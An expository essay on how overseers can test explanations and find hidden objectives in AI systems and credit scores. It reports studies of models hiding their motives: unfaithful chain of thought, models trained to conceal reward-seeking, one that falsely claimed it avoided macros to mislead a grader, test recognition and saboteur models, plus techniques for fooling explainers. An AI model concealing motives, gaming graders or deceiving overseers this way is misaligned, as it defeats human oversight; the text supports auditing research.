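The professional auditors who check very large platforms each year under the DSA have used weaker methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. All four covered Article 27(3), which requires a platform that offers several ways of ordering recommendations to let users choose between them and change their choice at any time.

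| Platform | What the auditors reported | Would this expose a control that does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | They compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Yes, if it did nothing that day |
| Facebook and Instagram | They confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach | No |
| TikTok | They could not get enough evidence about changes to the system during the period | They reached no finding on this |

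Only the YouTube auditors described testing what the control did, and they did not report the size of the effect. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although the two platforms have different users. The auditors also had to assess whether platforms showed personalised advertising to people they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Meta's platforms, the auditors accepted the ages that users had stated.

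Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not tell, while platforms with more confident auditors passed, sometimes without published evidence. If that continues, auditors will learn to say less about what they could not check. The sample is small, though, and the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests.

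The auditors followed an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. They inspect documents, question managers and confirm that a control works on the day they check it. This suits an approval process for invoices, which should work the same way next month, but a recommender system changes as it learns from its users. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, found that marking TikTok videos "Not Interested" reduced videos on an unwanted topic, but that the topic came to dominate many accounts' feeds again once the marking stopped. An auditor who compared the feed only immediately before and after the marking would have missed the topic's return.

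### Whether a model's reasoning mentions what moved it

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought of the retailer's customer-service assistant includes "she will rate this conversation now, so I should reassure her", the safety team has strong evidence that the assistant seeks high ratings. But the team also needs to know how often the chain of thought would omit such a motive.

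Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured whether models' reasoning described what had influenced their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with an added cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switched to D, the cue had probably caused the switch, since models changed their answers by chance only about 1% to 5% of the time. A second model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the professor's opinion.

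The study compared seven ordinary models with three reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through problems at length. The table shows how often a model described the cue's influence when the cue had changed its answer.

| Cue | Three reasoning models | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% to 68% | 13% |
| A black square beside one answer, as in earlier examples | 17% to 35% | 3% |
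| A long argument for one answer | 16% to 47% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 0% to 10% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The last row is bad news for the retailer, because a customer who expresses doubt is the ordinary case in its business.

Chua and Evans also tested one reason why ordinary models might do worse. Developers often train these models with a reward model that scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Chua and Evans did not have the real reward models, so they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses. It strongly preferred the ones that left out the cue. In their example, a response that admitted following the professor scored 0, and one that invented a historical justification scored 9. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the retailer should not let customers or a reward model score the assistant's reasoning,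 because training on those scores might remove the sentences that the safety team most needs to read.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, which mentioned the hints they used at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted a model's rate better than its size did.

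Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference. A regulator who reads only the assistant's replies to customers would miss much of what a safety team could find in the reasoning.

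### Newer models and less obvious influences

Anthropic's published reports on several Claude models had said that hint-based tests of a model's stated reasoning no longer worked, because newer models rarely used the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026) reports that every Claude model still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. A human designed the experiments and an automated system ran them. The human estimated a chance of around 85% that all the basic conclusions were right.

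All thirty models mentioned using a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was correct, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes find the correct answer without the hint, but the median was still 19 points after questions where this had happened were excluded. This is worrying because the assistant's reasoning may leave out the most in conversations that ended well, and overseers are less likely to examine the reasoning behind a good result than a bad one.

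These percentages depend on the judge. Claude 3 Opus rated the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 transcripts as much less faithful than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts, and there were no correct labels to show which was right. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little. For most of the newest models, the Redwood study also had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out hints that the full text mentioned.

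A more reassuring result concerns hints that take work to use. The researcher hides the answer in a puzzle, such as a long multiplication whose result points to option C. A model that can't solve the puzzle without writing out the steps has to reveal that it used the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. The models tended to write out their use of the hint even when they could have solved the puzzle without doing so, as long as nobody told them to conceal it.

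This should help an overseer detect misconduct that requires planning, such as an elaborate fraud. But reassuring a worried customer requires no planning, so an assistant that has learned to soothe people can do it without writing down why, even if nobody trained it to hide anything.

Even when the reasoning affects the answer, the model's later explanation may not mention that effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1, the most extreme insertions cut the rate at which the expected item appeared in answers from 99.7% to 26.4%. The model's explanations disclosed the influence of such thoughts only 5.1% of the time. For two Qwen models, the disclosure rates were 1.0% and 17.9%. The retailer should therefore save the assistant's reasoning from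 each conversation instead of asking the assistant later why it promised a refund.

### Explanations built to mislead

In most of these experiments, nobody designed the model to give false explanations. A company that wants to hide something can give false explanations that are much harder to detect. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that their shoes are wrong. The person at the door can confirm that he is wearing those shoes and that he did not get in, but he can't see whether the bouncer admits other people in the same shoes.

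Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a company can always do this if each person sees only one decision. They divide the facts about a person into legitimate ones, xₗ, and ones the company wants to hide, x_d. A decision rule C is legitimate if changing the hidden facts never changes its result:

C(xₗ, x_d) = C(xₗ, x_d′) for every xₗ, x_d and x_d′

A dishonest company first uses its discriminatory rule to reach a decision, y, about a person. It then looks for a legitimate rule, C′, that gives the same decision for that person, so that C′(xₗ) = y, and uses C′ to explain the decision. Such a rule always exists because it has to match only one case. The agency that replaced its postcode penalty with a lower weight for income did much the same thing.

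Comparing several decisions can expose a false explanation. If two people match on every factor the system may legitimately use but get different results, no rule based only on those factors can explain both. But an outsider has to find such a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan tested this with a neural network trained on German credit data and found that a user who made several requests was still unlikely to find one.

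LIME and SHAP are widely used programs that explain a decision by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. Many of these altered inputs don't resemble data about real people, and in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this. They built a system that used a racist rule for real cases but switched to a harmless one when it detected an artificial input. The explanations from LIME and SHAP then mostly described the harmless rule.

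Sebastian Bordt and colleagues turned this into a broader argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). Different explanation methods often give different accounts of the same decision, and usually no fact determines which is right, so a company in a dispute with a customer can choose the account that suits it. They concluded that such explanations are unsuitable when the company and the person it has to convince have opposing interests. They also concluded that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation could usually test the system directly.

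That argument is strong against explanations offered as proof, but an overseer can still treat them as claims to test. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, a 2024 paper, works out how many cases this takes. In its method, the auditor splits the cases into two groups and uses the decisions in one to check the explanations given in the other. The number of cases required depends mainly on how much of the population each explanation covers. If an explanation applies to 1% of customers, 10,000 further cases should include about 100 that can confirm or refute it. If it applies to one customer in a million, they will probably include none. An overseer should therefore be wary of explanations that fit hardly anyone else, which a company might prefer to give.

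Leonelli proposes a different design to avoid the problem. A language model would read a benefit application and extract facts such as income and residency, and a separate network of explicit probabilities, specified by experts, would do the reasoning. The explanation would then be a record of that reasoning instead of a reconstruction. The language model could still misread the application, and Leonelli accepts that translating ordinary language into the network's categories is an unsolved problem. The design may suit benefit claims, where the law already lists what matters, but it is harder to imagine for an assistant that must handle whatever customers write.

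### A procedure for testing an explanation

An overseer can apply these findings by using the explanation to predict the system's behavior, changing the stated cause, and comparing the predictions with what the system does in new cases. Each step can catch errors that the others miss.

Suppose the retailer's engineers report that the assistant refuses refunds because customers ask after the 30-day limit. To test this, someone who has seen only that explanation should write down what it implies for other cases before anyone looks at the results. It implies that the assistant refused all 400 late requests described earlier. The assistant refused 220, so the explanation is right 55% of the time. A rival explanation, that the assistant makes exceptions for customers who regularly leave ratings, correctly predicts 160 exceptions and 180 refusals, or 85% of the 400 cases.

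The rival explanation predicts much better, but it may still name the wrong cause, since the assistant might be responding to regular raters' politeness. A vague explanation such as "The assistant considers all the circumstances" never fails this test, because nobody can work out what it rules out. If two people derive different predictions from the same explanation, the overseer should send it back.

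The second step is to change only the stated cause. The engineers could take a refused request and move the purchase date from 40 days ago to 20. If the assistant then grants the refund, the date matters. The explanation may still be incomplete, so they should also restore the original date and change things the explanation leaves out, such as the customer's rating history. If that alone turns the refusal into a refund, the explanation has omitted a cause.

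Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when several reasons would each be enough for a refusal, so the engineers should also try changing facts together. They should test complete, realistic requests rather than ones with parts deleted or scrambled, because edited cases can look artificial, a weakness that Slack and colleagues' system exploited.

Software can carry out a rough version of this step on text by keeping only the words that an explanation names as important and checking whether the model still gives the same result. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used this test on a model that predicts which human rights a court case concerns. After they retrained the model to reduce stereotypes, its accuracy and fairness stayed about the same, but in all five training runs the explanations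 became worse at picking out words that were enough to produce the result. The retailer should therefore test the explanations again whenever it retrains the assistant, and test separately whether the assistant treats customers fairly.

In the third step, the overseer chooses new cases after the company has committed to an explanation. Otherwise the company can fit the explanation to the test, as the agency fitted its formula to one woman's score. The cases should come from the records of the assistant that customers use, because a company can give an accurate explanation of a test version, or of a score that it never sent to anyone.

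Results from fresh cases can also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues repeated a TikTok study about three and a half years later and found that watching videos now had the strongest influence on personalisation, whereas following accounts had the strongest influence in the original study. Repeating the study took about nine person-months. Choosing another measure of personalisation could also lead to completely different findings. An overseer should agree on the measure before seeing the results and repeat the test after every important update.

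Rare failures are the hardest to catch. If an explanation is wrong in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it is wrong in one conversation in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%. For a retailer with a million conversations a year, the explanation would then be wrong in about 100 of them, and the sample would probably have included no failures.

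## Looking for an objective the system does not report

An overseer can test an explanation only after someone has offered one. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria about her score, the agency had a formula and her data, so a court could order it to answer. A developer asked about a trained system's objective may have no answer to give.

### Why neither the developer nor the system may supply the answer

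Developers do not choose what a system learns, as CoinRun showed. Even with the weights and training data of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers had to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The retailer's engineers could sincerely tell a regulator that their customer-service assistant tries to solve customers' problems, because they wrote that in the specification.

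Asking the system takes little effort, and a confession would be useful evidence, but a denial is weak evidence. A system may be unable to put a learned pattern into words, may repeat what training taught it to say about itself, or may conceal the answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which had learned to cheat on programming tests, concealed its answer even though nobody had trained it to deceive. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when someone asked the model about its goals, it reasoned privately that it should not reveal its real aim of hacking Anthropic's servers.

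Watching the system more closely is only a partial remedy. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system may deliberately behave the way its testers expect an aligned one to.

### How Anthropic hid an objective in a model

To test whether investigators can find an unreported objective, someone has to train one into a model without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, even when the high-scoring reply was worse for the user. The retailer's assistant does much the same if it has learned to pursue stars.

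*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained in two stages. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of replies that advise the user to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

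Leaving some preferences out of the second stage lets researchers tell an objective from a collection of habits. A model that has only picked up 47 habits has no reason to act on the other five, but one that seeks high scores does. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. That model also began to exploit five preferences it had never practised. A copy that learned only by imitating high-scoring replies did not extend its habits in this way.

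The replication also shows how well concealment can work. At first, an automated questioner could get the model to explain that its odd habits came from flaws in reward models. After the researchers trained the model against such confessions, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already had that explanation. Concealment suited the planted objective because, according to the invented study, reward models give very low scores to replies that admit to flaws in training.

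### What the four teams could see

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send the model text and receive its replies through an API. The first three teams found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

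The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them corresponding to a recognisable concept. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* explains that these features led auditors to the training documents about reward models, sometimes after searching the data by meaning had failed. In other cases the search alone was enough. Anyone who had read about the invented Oxford study had most of the answer, because the documents listed the habits along with their supposed cause.

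Investigators also had the model write the user's side of a conversation. Its concealment training had covered only the assistant's side, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". The simulated user did so in only 1.2% of samples, and the method failed almost completely on the replicated model.

The fourth team could not look up the documents. A person who notices chocolate in an unlikely recipe has no obvious reason to think of reward models, and the model would not reveal the connection. Shah and colleagues conclude that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. That is probably right, but the game alone cannot establish it. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which mattered more. Only one team lacked both, so skill or luck may also have affected the result.

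People who know the answer cannot play again, so Anthropic later gave the game to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator won 13% of the time. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

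### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A method that finds one planted objective may miss another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The researchers then collected conversations in which the models confessed, had another model rewrite them without the confession, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. For one model in each pair, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made the behaviour harder to uncover.

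The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always use ordinary chat, and it had one additional tool in 12 of the 13 configurations. In each configuration, it audited every model 16 times, for a total of 896 audits.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that got the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |
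| A helper model that got the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that got the target to finish replies already begun | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, an internal adjustment meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because the investigator listed ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any one of them was right. An overseer who received that list would still have to work out which guess was true, and a list of ten common faults might occasionally include the right one by chance. The overseer could test the guesses on cases where the guessed objectives would lead to different choices.

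The averages also hide large differences between models. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and whose training had not penalised confessions. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and whose training had penalised confessions. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The retailer's assistant also learned from conversations, so audits of it would probably succeed less often than audits of the document-trained models, although nobody trained it to deny anything.

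### Having the evidence and missing the answer

A tool can turn up good evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the investigator did not use the tools it had. In two thirds of the audits where it could ask the target to continue plain text, it never did. The helper model made a large difference partly because it tried many varied prompts without the investigator having to come up with them.

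Other tools produced false leads. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead of the real one. The automated tester's summaries had a similar effect. Investigators that read them questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue suspicions taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help the investigator detect some behaviours, such as undue deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 audits with the summaries and 17 with chat alone. But its detections of a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

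The hardest step was forming the right hypothesis. One model wrote code to satisfy particular tests and presented it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed almost directly to the behaviour, but the investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigators read this as flattery.

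CK would have faced this gap even with everything on the court expert's list, because she would still have had to think of comparing the scores. The problem is far worse for a regulator with a large model's weights. Besides access, it needs people or software that can form hypotheses from what they find, and enough time to follow several leads.

### What access is worth

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on which kind of access helps most. Training data appeared decisive in the auditing game, while the best results in AuditBench came from ways of querying the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models whose training had penalised confessions, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

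AuditBench does not show that overseers need only ask questions, because none of its investigators could search the training data, the kind of access that mattered most in the game. The best query-based tools also required control over the format in which the model received text, which a public chat page does not offer.

Investigators in AuditBench also had to name only a behaviour, and many of the behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary replies. In the game, they had to find the motive that connected dozens of behaviours. If the target were the retailer's assistant, "it falsely promises refunds" would be a correct answer in AuditBench, but investigators in the game would need to answer "it does so to get high ratings". The first answer might be enough for a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the assistant, but the retailer needs the second to predict what will happen if customers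 give their ratings a week later.

More data can make the search harder. In a later version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some AI investigators only the general text from the first stage of training, which included the invented Oxford documents. Others also received the data from the second stage. The investigators with less data did better. They searched for something like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, while those with all the data apparently assumed that the fault lay in the second stage and mostly searched there. The retailer's team could make the opposite mistake if it read thousands of old conversations and never looked at how customers left ratings.

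### Reading an objective from internal activity

The sparse autoencoders in the early games helped AI investigators win only if the researchers had built them using the same documents that implanted the objective. They may have worked largely as a roundabout way of searching the training data, which would not help if the objective had no identifiable documents behind it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a method that does not depend on finding those documents. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies learn to reduce the average error:

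L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. If the description omits something important, the second copy should rebuild the activation less accurately. The trained pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An AI investigator with these descriptions could win the auditing game without any training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other internal tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activity, and found the habit identified there as a known bias of reward models.

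| Investigator in the auditing game | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and samples of training data | All found the objective |
| One human team | Queries only | Did not find it |
| AI investigator, 2025 | Chat, data search and internal tools | 13% alone, 42% with pooled findings |
| AI investigator, 2026 | Chat and older internal tools, no training data | Under 3% |
| AI investigator, 2026 | Chat and descriptions of activations, no training data | 12% to 15% |

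The 2025 and 2026 investigators used different models and software, so only the last two rows allow a fair comparison. The descriptions helped investigators find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. This fits the difference between the two studies, since questioning is a good way to collect behaviours and examining internal activity may be more useful for connecting them.

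The method is unreliable on details. Descriptions often mention things that are not in the text the model was reading, so the researchers trust broad themes more than specific claims, and recurring themes more than those that appear once. The results also depend on which layer they examine. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The method is also not entirely independent of the training data, because the describing copy starts with the target's weights and so contains whatever the target learned from the Oxford documents.

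Researchers can check a description of a model's activity by editing it and seeing whether the corresponding change to the activity alters the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activity, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the descriptions had captured a cause of its choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through the public API.

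*Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains models to report behaviours they have learned. In AuditBench, an investigator using such an adapter identified hidden behaviours more often than with any of the other query-based or internal tools. Ordinary questioning had failed on many of these models because they had been trained not to confess, so it is encouraging that further training can recover some of what they conceal. But the adapter's answer is still a model's report, so an overseer would have to test it like any other explanation.

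### What audits found before release

Developers now use some of these methods on models they intend to release, and publish findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 explained the Russian replies. Descriptions of the model's activity kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, as though Russian were the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The developer then knew what to change, which it could not have learned from a description of the replies alone.

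The audit also examined whether an apparent deception was planned. Testers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the moment it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. A second method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, supported the finding that it had calculated the answer early.

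Claude Mythos Preview's system card describes a more troubling case from training, in which the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain why, but the descriptions of its activity referred to misleading whoever graded the task. An overseer could reasonably suspect that the model had learned to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, though one transcript cannot show how widely it pursued that aim.

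Some models also appear to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in Opus 4.6's activity in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. They still matter for every audit, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test gives investigators less to find.

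These audits found particular behaviours, but none fully stated what a model pursues. For example, an automated tester that Anthropic built for its Claude 4 audit found that the model tends to drift into talk of spiritual bliss. When the researchers tried the tester on models with implanted behaviours, it uncovered seven out of ten, but a person had to read through many suspicious conversations to identify them.

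Anthropic has also tested its whole pre-release procedure. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind trial in which a person working with an automated investigator examined five models. The pair identified all three that would sabotage the company and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so the trial provides little evidence about models that do hide it.

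### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

Researchers can score these audits only because they know what they planted. Objectives that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, while a real fault may be more spread out.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because the training that installs them may damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 80 models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. They implanted the same rules again with a method that compares better and worse replies, which preserved more of the models' general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions partway through its calculation, became better at recovering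 the rule in the models whose abilities improved most. In a separate set of 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test.

The logit lens helped little in AuditBench, and damaged test models may be part of the reason. A developer that tries auditing tools on badly made test models could therefore discard a tool that would work on its own product, or trust one that detects only traces of artificial training.

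AuditBench also cannot show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model had a hidden behavior and the investigator made ten guesses in every audit. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, which are too few to estimate how often this happens.

An audit that finds nothing should reassure an overseer only as much as its chance of success justifies. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a hidden objective, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such an objective 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5%:

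(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

If the audit would succeed only 22% of the time, as on AuditBench's hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8%. The retailer does not know which rate applies to its assistant, because both rates come from models in which somebody had planted what the auditors were meant to find.

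## Obtaining information that the developer keeps secret

The three teams that found Anthropic's planted objective could search samples of the model's training data because Anthropic had provided them. An overseer outside the company has to ask for such material, and the company may answer that the material is a trade secret. SCHUFA gave OQ that answer, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria gave it to CK, but European courts no longer accept it by itself.

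### What counts as a trade secret

Under EU Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula qualifies if the agency guards it. Most of what an overseer would want from an AI developer probably qualifies too, such as the model's weights, training data, reward details and unpublished test results.

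The second condition is broader than it looks, because Recital 14 of the directive treats information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would be likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. On that reading, even an internal memo recording that the retailer's customer-service assistant makes false promises about refunds might be a trade secret, since customers would leave if they read it.

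Other parts of the directive limit the consequences. Article 1 preserves rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities in the public interest. Article 3 makes it lawful to discover a secret by observing or testing a product that is available to the public, unless a valid duty, such as a contract term, forbids it. If the retailer's terms of use allow it, anyone can therefore ask the assistant about a stuck refund and publish the reply, but they still can't see the weights or the training conversations.

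Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets and the copyright in software, but the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". Since a company and a data subject can both rely on this recital, somebody has to decide between them.

### Who decides, under paragraphs 67 to 76

Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Vienna court asked whether this was compatible with the GDPR, and whether a company could show its secrets only to the authority or court.

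The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule (paragraph 75). The right to data protection is not absolute, so it must be balanced against other rights in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. Any restriction on access must be necessary and proportionate (paragraph 70), and where possible the company should give the information in a way that doesn't infringe anyone's rights (paragraph 72).

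The judges took the procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a Swedish construction dispute in which one side wanted the site's staff register as evidence. Under that procedure, a court may examine the contested material itself and then release all, some or none of it to the other side. In paragraph 74, the judges extend this to trade secrets. A credit agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the data subject receives.

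If a company claims secrecy, someone with authority will therefore look at what it wanted to hide. This makes the claim risky for a company that has nothing worth protecting or whose formula does not match its explanation. The company also cannot easily object that the authority might publish the material, because Article 54(2) of the GDPR binds an authority's members and staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

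CK may still never see the evidence. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, Article 9 of the directive lets a court limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The Vienna court had this article in mind when it asked about showing material to the court alone. The CJEU quoted the article but did not say whether CK or her lawyer must be among those who see the disputed material.

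An overseer of AI systems could adopt most of this procedure. A developer that calls its reward secret would still give it to the overseer, and they would argue only about who else may see it.

### SCHUFA's formula in the German courts

For years German law protected credit formulas almost completely. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a claim by a woman who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. According to Blasek (2025), the ruling protected the formula, the general figures used in it, the weight of each element and the way SCHUFA formed its comparison groups. Blasek adds that the secrecy was never absolute, because independent experts assess the method and SCHUFA discloses it to the supervisory authority. But consumers had to trust that the experts and the authority had understood the method.

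The same court returned to the question under the GDPR on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023, SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of the scores about him that it had given its clients over the previous twelve months. Next to each score, the table rated types of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "--". His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in reports to the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

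The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score most. SCHUFA appealed and won in all four cases. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges' written reasons rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at the rating for each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as two very different scores for the same bank. The CJEU's limits still apply, so SCHUFA does not have to disclose the formula.

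SCHUFA won because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had affected anyone. The Federal Court of Justice held that a person has a right to this explanation only if a business relied decisively on the score when it made, carried out or ended a contract. Austria's highest administrative court had taken a similar position in June. The Dresden court must now examine what happened to each claimant.

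A rejected customer can rarely prove what a bank relied on, so the judges made proof easier. If SCHUFA sent a score to a business and the business made an unfavourable decision at about the same time, a court presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. This departed from the stricter approach of six other appeal courts. SCHUFA cannot rebut the presumption just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

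Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people get an explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so the right of access only limits damage afterwards. Her objection is even stronger for overseers, because the retailer would have to wait until the assistant had cost someone money before asking how it weighs honesty against ratings.

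The judges also questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score". SCHUFA told the court that it calculates this score for consumers and sends it to nobody else. If that is true, the base score has not affected any contract, so SCHUFA does not have to explain it. Consumers lose little as a result, because an explanation of the base score would not reveal much about the score that made a bank refuse a loan.

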